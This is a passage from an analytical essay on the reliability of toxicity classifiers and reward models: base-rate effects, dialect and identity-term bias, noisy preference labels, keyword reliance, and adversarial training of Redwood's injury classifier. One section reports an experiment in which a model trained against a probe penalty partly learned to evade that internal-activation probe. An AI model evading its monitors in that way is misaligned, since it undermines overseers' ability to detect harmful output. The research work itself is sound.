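These results could be a sign of fragility, with the score coming apart from toxicity as developers push it down. But high scores would also become less reliable if the classifier had not changed at all. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and that a fraction p of all texts are toxic. Then:

share of flagged texts that are toxic = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.02(1 − p))

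If 10% of 10,000 texts are toxic, the classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 toxic texts and 180 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so 82% of the flagged texts are toxic. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, the classifier flags 40 of the 50 toxic texts and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Only 17% of the flagged texts are then toxic, even though the classifier's error rates on toxic and harmless texts have not changed.

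The same reasoning applies to individual scores. Jigsaw calibrates Perspective so that a score of 0.9 should mean a 90% chance that a text is toxic, but this can hold only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose 10% of the texts in that mix were toxic. A score of 0.9 then means that the wording raised the odds of toxicity from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. If only 0.5% of texts are toxic, the odds start at 1:199, and the same factor gives a 29% chance that the text is toxic.

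A drop in correlation with human ratings doesn't prove that the classifier got worse. In the invented example, the correlation between being flagged and being toxic falls from 0.79 to 0.36 as toxic texts become rarer.

Base rates can therefore explain most of what Welbl and colleagues found. They would make high scores unreliable, and more so with stronger detoxification, even as average toxicity kept falling. They might also explain why the share of flagged texts that mention "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%. If these texts stayed as common as before while other flagged texts disappeared, their share would rise that much once the total number of flagged texts had dropped to about a seventh. The published rates count prompts rather than texts, so they don't show whether the total fell that far.

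Base rates don't explain which harmless texts get flagged. The 2% error rate in the example is an average, and the real rate seems to be much higher for texts that name certain groups. Even before any detoxification, "gay" was about six times as common in flagged texts as in the model's output overall. The classifier already relied on keywords then, and this became more noticeable once most of the truly toxic text was gone.

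If selection itself made a score less reliable, we would also expect the classifier used for selection to be affected more than one that was not, but the evidence for this is mixed. The strictest training filter used Perspective, and Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.30 while BERT's barely changed. But the output filter used BERT, and there Perspective's correlation fell while BERT's held up. With 300 texts per version, chance alone could shift these correlations by about 0.1. Combining all three methods returned both correlations to roughly their starting values, but only three of that version's texts were in the highest quarter of the scale, too few to say much about high scores.

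For the larger argument, the direction of the errors matters more than their number, because the dangerous errors are toxic texts that score low, and the false positives here are harmless texts that score high. About 105 of the 300 texts for each version came from the lowest quarter of the scale. That is enough to reveal toxic texts with low scores if they are common, but not if they occur once in a thousand texts. Selection also put only mild pressure on the score, since the output filter chose from at most four drafts and the training filter gave the model no feedback on how its own writing scored.

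### What else the methods removed

If a developer filters text by toxicity score, the filter removes harmless text with high scores along with the abuse. To measure how this harms the language model, researchers look at how well it predicts text of a given kind. The usual measure is the loss per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Lower is better for both.

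The strictest training filter made the model about as good at predicting web text as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters. This was partly intended, since the loss rose by 34% on the pages most likely to be toxic and by only 7% on those least likely to be. But Welbl and colleagues found that filtering also affected harmless text unevenly. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among sentences about four ethnic groups, those about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but their loss increased the most. Filtering therefore did more than exaggerate biases the model already had.

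Dialect had a similar effect. Perspective gave 28% of a sample of tweets in African-American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15% of tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Filtering by that score hurt the model's predictions more for African-American English. Perspective also rated the filtered model's continuations of the African-American English tweets as more toxic, but human ratings showed no clear difference between the dialects.

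In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found much the same with GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. They tested a filter that chose the least toxic of ten drafts, further training on comments that annotators had marked as harmless, and two methods called PPLM and GeDi. GeDi adjusts the model's word probabilities using a second, smaller model trained on toxicity data. To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same content in African-American and White-aligned English.

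On harmless tweets, PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that mentioned a minority identity. Stronger detoxification widened such gaps. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high for African-American English as for White-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting in this test it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme case. Xu and colleagues used a much weaker setting in their main comparison after finding that GeDi's default made perplexity nearly infinite.

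They also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but the continuations were usually less fluent and drifted off topic, especially after prompts in African-American English. Welbl and colleagues' annotators, however, noticed hardly any loss of quality. The studies used different models, and people may notice small differences in side-by-side comparisons that they miss when rating one text at a time. Welbl and colleagues had also removed the repetitive samples that PPLM sometimes produces. Reinforcement learning on sentiment or toxicity scores can also cause repetition.

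Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to training data in which mentions of minorities and features of African-American English correlate with the toxic label. If so, better data might prevent much of it. But a developer who watches only the toxicity score would see steady improvement while the model became less useful to some users.

Checking the overall loss may not reveal the problem either, as Welbl and colleagues show with a short proof. Suppose an output filter rejects every text on some topic, but lets a rejected text through with a tiny probability ε. The filtered system still gives each text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, taking the negative logarithm and dividing by n gives:

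increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and a text has 1,000 tokens, the average loss increases by at most 0.018. The filter could therefore almost eliminate a topic while barely changing the average loss.

### Training against a detector

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, came closer to the way developers train chatbots. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, making the better one in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without any alignment training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, a detector paired the least toxic reply with the most toxic one.

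In one version of the experiment, the detector was an ordinary toxicity classifier that read the text. Another version used a probe, which is a logistic regression on the model's internal activations, and a third averaged ten probes. On 100 new comments, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier, 14% with one probe and 15% with the average of ten.

To see whether detectors still worked, Wehner and Fritz calculated the probability that a probe would score a randomly chosen toxic reply above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

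| Detector used in training | Probes used in training | Probes kept out of training | New probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes still worked after being used as the training target, and they did worse when the text classifier was the target. Wehner and Fritz had not expected this. They suggest that training on a probe's choices favors preserving the internal distinction that the probe detects.

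The probes may only have seemed to fail, because the text classifier also supplied the labels for testing them. After training against the classifier, a larger share of the replies it still flagged could have been mistakes, as with the descriptions of beer, and a probe that correctly ignored them would have been counted as wrong.

A second experiment gave the model a more direct way to evade the probes. Wehner and Fritz trained it to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, so training could change the model's activations to lower that score. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The single probe used in training had an accuracy of 0.942, down from 0.974 without the penalty, so the model had learned to evade it slightly. New probes trained afterwards recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, reaching 0.973.

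Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once, and the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. More importantly for selection, the classifier that chose the training pairs in the first version also judged the final replies, and nobody collected human ratings. We therefore can't tell from the 11% whether the model had become less toxic or had partly learned to write toxic replies that the classifier missed.

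## How much of the failure came from the labels?

A classifier can fail because it learned its labels badly, or because it learned them well and the labels were wrong. We can tell these apart by comparing the classifier with a hypothetical perfect learner, which predicts the exact share of raters who would call a text toxic under the same instructions. If the perfect learner would also get a text wrong, the error comes from what the model was trained to predict. Otherwise, it comes from how the real model learned or from the examples it learned from.

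Many of the failures described so far can't be blamed on poor labels, because a perfect learner given the same labels would have avoided them. People still recognized the insults in Gil and colleagues' misspelt comments and agreed on the negated statements in *HateCheck*. A few nonsense words in front of a film review don't change how readers think the reviewer felt about the film. Perspective's raters were different people from the *HateCheck* annotators, but it is hard to believe they would have read nearly all the negated sentences the opposite way.

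### What the Wikipedia raters agreed on

Much of the early work on toxicity grew out of one project. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked at least ten crowdworkers per comment whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. Only 0.9% of a random sample were attacks, so they took most of the comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those comments were attacks.

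The raters often disagreed. Wulczyn and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect from chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Their alpha was 0.45, similar to that of other crowdsourced studies of abuse. Raters can agree on most comments even with an alpha this low. If they call 12% of comments attacks, an alpha of 0.45 means that two raters disagree on about 12% of comments, compared with about 21% if they answered at random at that rate.

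Wulczyn and colleagues compared a classifier with human raters by having 8,000 comments rated twenty times each. They treated ten of each comment's ratings as the truth and tested how well other raters, or the classifier, could predict them. The rank correlation was 0.54 for a single rater, 0.65 for three raters pooled and 0.71 for ten. A logistic regression over short strings of characters, one of the simplest models available, scored 0.66. On ordinary comments, it predicted general opinion slightly better than three people did, though it could still improve, since a perfect learner would do at least as well as the ten raters.

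That is useful only if general opinion among these raters is the right target. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about their 4,053 crowdworkers and conceded that Wikipedia's editors might judge comments differently. They left open "who defines the truth for the property in question".

### Harmless sentences with high scores

Models trained on Wikipedia comments made one mistake that looks like prejudice among the raters. They gave very high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the choice of comments instead. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in their test set were toxic, and if the same was true of the training data, then:

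share of comments with "gay" that are toxic = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the comments containing the word "gay" were labeled toxic, compared with fewer than one in ten overall. All of those labels could have been correct. A perfect learner would still score "I am a gay man" close to zero, because hardly any rater would object to it. But a real model had to learn from the sample, and on these figures, only about 270 of the 127,820 training comments were harmless and contained the word.

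Dixon and colleagues tried to repair this without changing any labels. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms, assumed they were harmless (a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were), and added them to the training data. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They then tested the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting different identity terms into templates.

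Their measure of bias starts with the false positive rate, FPR, which is the share of harmless sentences that a model flags. For each identity term t, they took the gap between the rate for sentences with that term and the rate for all the sentences, and added up the gaps:

unevenness = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

They did the same for toxic sentences the model missed. The last two rows of the table give the probability that a model scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

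| | Original model | Random passages added | Passages with identity terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness, harmless sentences flagged | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Unevenness, toxic sentences missed | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Ranking of template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Ranking of ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The targeted passages reduced the unevenness in false positives by 29%, while the random ones did not reduce it. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the bias or its reduction.

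The repair reduced the unevenness, which supports the sceptic's view that better data would have prevented such failures. But 71% of the unevenness remained, and Dixon and colleagues first had to list the terms by hand. Their model needed extra examples to learn that a harmless sentence stays harmless when it names a group. A person who understood what makes a comment toxic would not need separate examples for each group.

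### Labels that penalized a dialect

The evidence against the labels is stronger for African-American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used each tweet's words to estimate how likely it was to be in African-American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

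The correlation alone doesn't show that the raters were wrong. The researchers who built the smaller collection had searched for terms from a database of hate speech, and such a search may turn up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in another. So Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with new raters on 1,351 of the tweets. Some raters saw only the text, some also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and some received a prompt to think about the author's likely race. Raters who saw only the text said that a tweet in African-American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The figure was 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

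The words were the same each time, so the difference came from what the raters had been told. A perfect learner trained on the first group's answers would reproduce their higher rate of offensive labels. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that raters who are thinking about race may try not to seem prejudiced, so the lower rates may not be the right ones. About 75% of the raters described themselves as White.

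Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection labeled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The other wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. These figures, often cited as proof of biased labels, also show that the classifiers added to that bias. Human raters had marked all of these tweets as harmless, so a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would have flagged none of them.

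Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African-American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because raters had labelled most of the African-American English offensive and the classifier usually did the same. The problem also extended beyond two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports a similar comparison on five sets of tweets, with evidence of racial bias in all of them.

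### What Perspective was supposed to measure

Perspective's labels did not match its definition of toxicity, a deeper problem that fairer raters would not have solved. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Under Jigsaw's published definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and must also be likely to make people leave a discussion. Under the instructions for annotators, either condition was enough.

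Suppose 10% of comments are rude, 6% would drive people away, and 4% fit both descriptions. Jigsaw's definition covers only that 4%, while the annotators' instructions cover comments that fit either description, or 10 + 6 − 4 = 12%. A model that learned these labels perfectly would flag three times as many comments as the definition covers, and two-thirds of its flags would be wrong under that definition. More labels of this kind would only make the model better at reproducing the mismatch.

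The second condition is also doubtful as a property of a text, because the same insult may drive one reader away and keep another reading. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there.

Perspective also scored each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about who was speaking to whom. Context can change a judgement in either direction. Raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment were more lenient when they knew the dialect, whereas *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that raters judged more texts toxic when they had context. If the same text should get different scores in two contexts, a model given only the text will get at least one of them wrong, however well it learned.

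Readers also disagree with one another, so a single score can't match all their judgments. According to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective about comments it rated 90% likely to be toxic. Setting a separate cutoff for each person improved accuracy by 86%, and setting one for each demographic group improved it by 22%.

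Base rates may explain part of the 50% figure, though, as they did with detoxified text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic. Where 10% of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.9 on that scale has only an even chance of being toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues can't say which of these faults caused which of Perspective's biases, because Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. They call the disparities "measurable but not explicable". They also point out that Jigsaw published far more about its tool than its competitors did, so a long list of known faults doesn't mean Perspective was worse than the alternatives.

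One result looks like a major failure but has little bearing on whether the labels were to blame. Pozzobon took about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and scored them again in February 2023. The paper reports that 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic, although its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, imply 46%. Another 232 prompts went from harmless to toxic. Jigsaw had retrained the model between the two dates without telling users about every change.

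Nobody had altered the prompts or optimized anything against the score, so the result shows that Perspective's scoring changed. It doesn't show that the concept of toxicity is fragile, so it shouldn't count as another case of a learned value breaking. The newer scores may even be better. The change is still serious for researchers, because nobody will be able to rescore old texts after Perspective closes.

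### Preference data have their own faults

The labels objection would clearly separate the classifiers from reward models if reward models learned from much better labels. Recent work gives several reasons to doubt that they do. The first is that raters contradict themselves.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly identical material. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, and in 136 (20%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, although such an exchange seems to offer little basis for a preference.

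In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores for requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The raters' inconsistency resembles that of a classifier whose output changes when someone rewords a sentence. Inattention may explain some of it, but Ghafouri and colleagues say it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

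The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower, a difference that wouldn't average out over many raters as random inconsistency would. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much of this data records "noise as signal", but this goes further than their experiments. They trained no reward models, so they don't know whether the filtered ratings would produce a better one.

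Both collections contain ratings on a scale, while most reward models learn from comparisons. Comparisons are not very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. The figure was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

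This puts a limit on what even a perfect reward model could do. Suppose that a person picks their favourite of two responses with probability p each time, and that p is the same for every pair. The chance of making the same choice twice is then:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, so p = 0.8

A perfect model would always predict the favourite and would be right 80% of the time. If instead some pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are coin flips, the limit falls to 68%. The experiment was small and concerned how chatbots use what they remember about a user, so the limit could well be different for other tasks. This kind of noise does not ruin a reward model by itself, since the Bradley–Terry formula already treats each choice as probabilistic. A favourite that wins 80% of the time gets a reward 1.39 higher than its rival's.

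Systematic preferences for a certain style are more worrying, because more data would only reinforce them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train many reward models. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The responses with lists may also have been better answers, so these figures don't prove that style swayed the raters.

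To isolate style, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. They showed the pairs to four reward models trained on that collection and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models chose the list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. The gap between the 89.5% and the 65.5% doesn't show that training exaggerated a human preference, because the two figures come from different kinds of pairs. On the rewritten pairs, people also tended to favour lists, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time.

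Jargon and vagueness are clearer cases of exaggeration. For these two features, the reward models went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs, choosing answers that sounded expert or made many broad claims. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. A model that had learned these people's preferences perfectly would not have made this mistake. As with the dialect classifiers, a modest tilt in the training labels seems to have become much stronger in the model.

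Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried much the same remedy as Dixon and colleagues. They added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse, and trained the reward models further. As with the earlier remedy, someone had to identify the feature first. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated response fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with little effect on a standard benchmark. But the models' choices still differed from the human majority's on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%.

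### Whose preferences?

Developers of reward models also decide whose judgements count. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI used four criteria to choose labellers, one of which was agreement with the company's own researchers. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students labelled the data. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that PRISM, which sought a broader group of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, found that preferences varied with the person and the context.

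Even with a broad group of raters, developers still have to combine their answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a question and 40% prefer a gentle one. A perfect reward model of the pooled comparisons gives the blunt answer a reward 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. A chatbot that simply maximizes this reward will be blunt every time, so 40% of people will always get the answer they like less, even though the reward model is correct about the group as a whole. Perspective had the same difficulty with readers who disagree about rudeness, but training a chatbot can turn the preference of a narrow majority into the only way it answers.

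Better methods can reduce some of these faults. The *Omni-Reward* team wrote an explicit criterion for each comparison and reached an alpha of 0.701, well above the 0.45 for Wikipedia comments. But they discarded 15% of their samples because the annotators could not agree, which would have raised alpha if they calculated it afterwards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that verified, clearly defined preferences improved reward models on every benchmark tested, but that some preferences remained "inherently ill-defined" despite a structured procedure.

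Preference labels have one advantage over Perspective's. The rater and the reward model both see the user's request along with the two responses, which removes much of the trouble with scoring texts in isolation. Perspective's definition also conflicted with its instructions, a mistake that other developers can avoid. These differences partly justify dismissing the dialect results or the muddled definition as peculiar to toxicity labels, but both kinds of data suffer from noisy raters, skewed samples and a narrow choice of people.

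Problems with the labels can't explain why classifiers missed negation or failed when a few nonsense words were added, since people had no trouble with those texts. These are the failures sceptics most need to explain, and to set them aside they have to argue that the models were too small or had too little pretraining to learn what a better model could have learned from the same labels.

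## Do larger pretrained classifiers still rely on keywords?

The best way to test whether size and pretraining reduce keyword reliance would be to train models of several sizes on the same toxicity labels, with and without pretraining, and compare how they handle negation, quotation and harmless swearing. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but several studies cover parts of it. *HateCheck* (2020) tested two pretrained BERT models, and both misjudged nearly nine in ten negated hateful statements. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't eliminate keyword reliance, though BERT was small and had little pretraining by current standards.

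### What pretraining improved

Pretraining has helped most clearly with texts unlike those a classifier was trained on. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared thirteen models, from simple word counts to BERT and its successors. In one experiment, they trained sentiment classifiers on short reviews by film critics and tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers, then did the reverse. The pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy on the unfamiliar reviews than the older models did. In another experiment, models judged how similar two sentences were. On unfamiliar text, a recurrent network's performance fell by more than 35%, while that of RoBERTa, a model like BERT pretrained on more text, rose slightly.

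Size didn't have the same effect, as larger versions of BERT lost about as much performance on unfamiliar text as smaller ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining text may matter. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because one of the older methods used about 840 billion tokens and BERT only about 3 billion. Their tests covered natural changes of topic and style, not deliberate attempts to fool the models, so the results support the sceptic only for that kind of change.

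According to Lees and colleagues, Jigsaw launched Perspective's pretrained model in December 2021 for ten additional languages, while English stayed on the older system. The launched model had 268 million parameters, and Jigsaw hoped to adopt a smaller version with 102 million later. Jigsaw also planned to move the other languages to the pretrained model, so a test of Perspective on English text is a test of that model only if it was run after English moved.

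The change made little difference on ordinary English comments. The older system ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 97.4% of the time, and the new model 97.7%. The new model handled disguised spellings better, but it also beat two other pretrained models that had fixed vocabularies, so the improvement probably comes from reading raw bytes.

Pretraining did not remove the problem with identity terms. For each term, Lees and colleagues calculated the probability that a toxic sentence without it would score above a harmless sentence with it. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the probability was 0.5 or less, no better than guessing. The model also ranked veiled abuse, such as microaggressions, above harmless text only about 60% of the time. The version with 2.6 times as many parameters did just 0.3 percentage points better.

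Another way to benefit from pretraining, which takes less compute, is to leave a large model unchanged and train a simple classifier on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for each text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, did this with 10,000 online comments and two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The classifiers ranked toxic comments above harmless ones 85% to 90% of the time. When the researchers added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the underlying model, this rate fell to about 50%, but the classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

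They describe the noise as tiny, enough to turn an embedding by about one degree. But their formula for random noise adds it to every coordinate separately, and there are at least 896 coordinates. An embedding has length 1, and the noise would have a length of about:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

That would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees, which makes the collapse less surprising. Sahoo and colleagues report similar collapses with other kinds of noise, but they didn't test a real update or change the wording of any comment, so the result isn't direct evidence about keyword reliance.

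### Words that still decide the score

Calling a group "disgusting" is often abusive, but telling someone to stop doing so is not. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) checked whether classifiers could tell the difference, or whether describing a group with negative emotion words was enough to trigger an abuse label. They tested three RoBERTa-based classifiers, each trained on a different large collection of English text, on 280 sentences from *HateCheck*. Half the sentences attacked a group in such terms, and half objected to the attack.

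Any classifier of this type needs a cutoff above which a score counts as abusive. Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated the accuracy at every possible cutoff from 0 to 1, took the area under that curve, and subtracted it from 1. Because half the sentences are hateful, the result depends only on the average scores of the two halves:

reliance = ½ × [1 − (average hateful score − average harmless score)]

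A perfect classifier gets 0, and one that gives the hateful and harmless halves the same average score gets 0.5. The three classifiers got 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50, which means their average scores for hateful and harmless sentences differed by only about 0.20, 0.18 and 0. All three were built on the same kind of pretrained model, so the training data probably explains most of the difference between them, but none of the three training sets prevented the problem.

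RoBERTa is much smaller than the models companies now use for moderation. *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026, not peer reviewed) tested Perspective, four general chat models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama Guard 3, a moderation model. The researchers asked the chat models whether each text was hate speech, without first training them on hate speech labels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on REACT, a multilingual collection of sentences with separate labels for hate and profanity. For comparison, the last row shows how often two annotators agreed.

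| | Hate, no profanity | Hate with profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 13 | 60 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57 | 81 | 98 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 64 | 80 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 74 | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 77 | 96 | 97 | 83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 80 | 97 | 77 |
| Agreement between annotators | 92 | 95 | 96 | 86 |

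Every model caught more hate speech when it contained profanity. The gap was 47 percentage points for Perspective and 16 to 24 points for the others. The gap is unlikely to be entirely due to hate speech without profanity being subtler, because annotators agreed about it almost as often. The newer models seem to depend on profanity much less than Perspective does, but still a good deal more than people do.

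A cleaner test changes only the profanity in a sentence. When Ye and colleagues masked the profanity in hateful *HateCheck* sentences, every model missed more of the hate, but they concede that masking sometimes removes the hate itself. Adding a swear word to the end of a harmless sentence avoids that problem, and it caused large drops in accuracy across the models. But a sentence about a minority that ends in a swear word can sound hostile, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. The paper's printed rules for sorting the *HateCheck* sentences also seem to have some labels swapped, which makes it hard to check which sentences went into which test.

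Ye and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more sensitive to profanity, but the evidence is thin because only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. On harmless profanity in REACT, the larger Qwen model got 77% correct and the smaller one 88%. But when the prompt included a few labelled examples, the larger model did better, with 88% against 72%. Specialized training didn't reliably solve the problem either. Llama Guard 3 was the most robust model on the altered *HateCheck* sentences, but it tied for last place on harmless profanity in REACT.

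Keyword reliance also affects the models that screen requests to chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) reports that current safeguards often respond to keywords that happened to go with a label in the training data, and that they perform much worse when those keywords become more or less common. Fixing this required both weakening the keywords' influence and training the models in a way that promoted the intended features.

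Why would a model that can follow a sentence still go by single words? *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, offers an intuitive explanation. Words such as "exploit" are common in requests that a model should refuse, though they also appear in harmless ones. Training picks up the easy cue first, which then leaves little pressure to learn the intent behind a request. The cross-entropy loss of a toxicity classifier shows how this could happen. The rate at which the loss changes with the model's raw output z is:

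s − t

Suppose a comment is toxic (t = 1) and the model initially gives it a score s of 0.5. The pressure to raise the score is t − s = 0.5. If a swear word alone is enough to lift the score to 0.99, the pressure drops to 0.01, and the comment contributes almost nothing more to training. Only comments that the model misclassifies because of the swear word still exert strong pressure, and these may be rare. A larger model has more capacity to learn what the sentence means, but the same labels don't put much more pressure on it to do so.

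If that is right, the remedy is to add examples in which the keyword gives the wrong answer, which can be toxic comments without the keyword or harmless comments with it. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, designed a remedy that uses only the first kind. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on 36,000 comments, and it labelled 97.7% of 10,000 new ones correctly. They then had a language model list the words that seemed responsible for the errors and write toxic sentences without any of them, which they added to the training data. They removed no words from the original comments.

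These additions could teach a classifier that toxic text doesn't need the listed words, but not that harmless text can contain them. Garg and colleagues decided against adding harmless sentences with those words because they considered the words inherently toxic. But sentences that quote hate to denounce it are harmless and contain such words, and Nejadgholi and colleagues' classifiers failed on them. Dixon and colleagues had earlier addressed this other half of the problem by adding harmless passages that contained identity terms.

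### A narrow concept with careful labels

Most of the usual excuses for a classifier's failures don't apply to Redwood Research's injury classifier. Redwood chose injury partly because people without special training could recognize it fairly easily. The team built the classifier on a pretrained model with 304 million parameters and trained the first version on about 166,000 labelled texts (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). When the contractors labelling story continuations were unsure about one, the team counted it as an injury to make the classifier cautious.

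The team then trained the classifier on texts that had fooled it, in three rounds. Contractors wrote the first 1,492 by hand. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, paraphrased them to produce another 12,514. For the last 4,904, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Each new version of the classifier was trained on the same total number of examples, so any improvement came from the kind of example rather than the amount.

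Contractors without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to fool the first version and 44 minutes to fool the last. The shorter times in the Astral Codex Ten essay are for contractors who had the tool. The remaining failures were somewhat less blatant. Of the ten that Redwood examined for the first version, the worst involved a character who had lost a hand. For the last version, the worst was a scene in the afterlife in which a dead woman sees her father, implying that he has died too. Contractors increasingly had to hint at harm instead of naming it, which suggests that the classifier had become hard to fool with explicit injuries.

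But Redwood's own researchers, who approached the task differently, still built examples with direct injuries. The contractors' times therefore overstate how robust the classifier was against other people. The project did not reach its original aim, which the team's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), describes as a system that, as far as Redwood could tell, never produced an injurious continuation.

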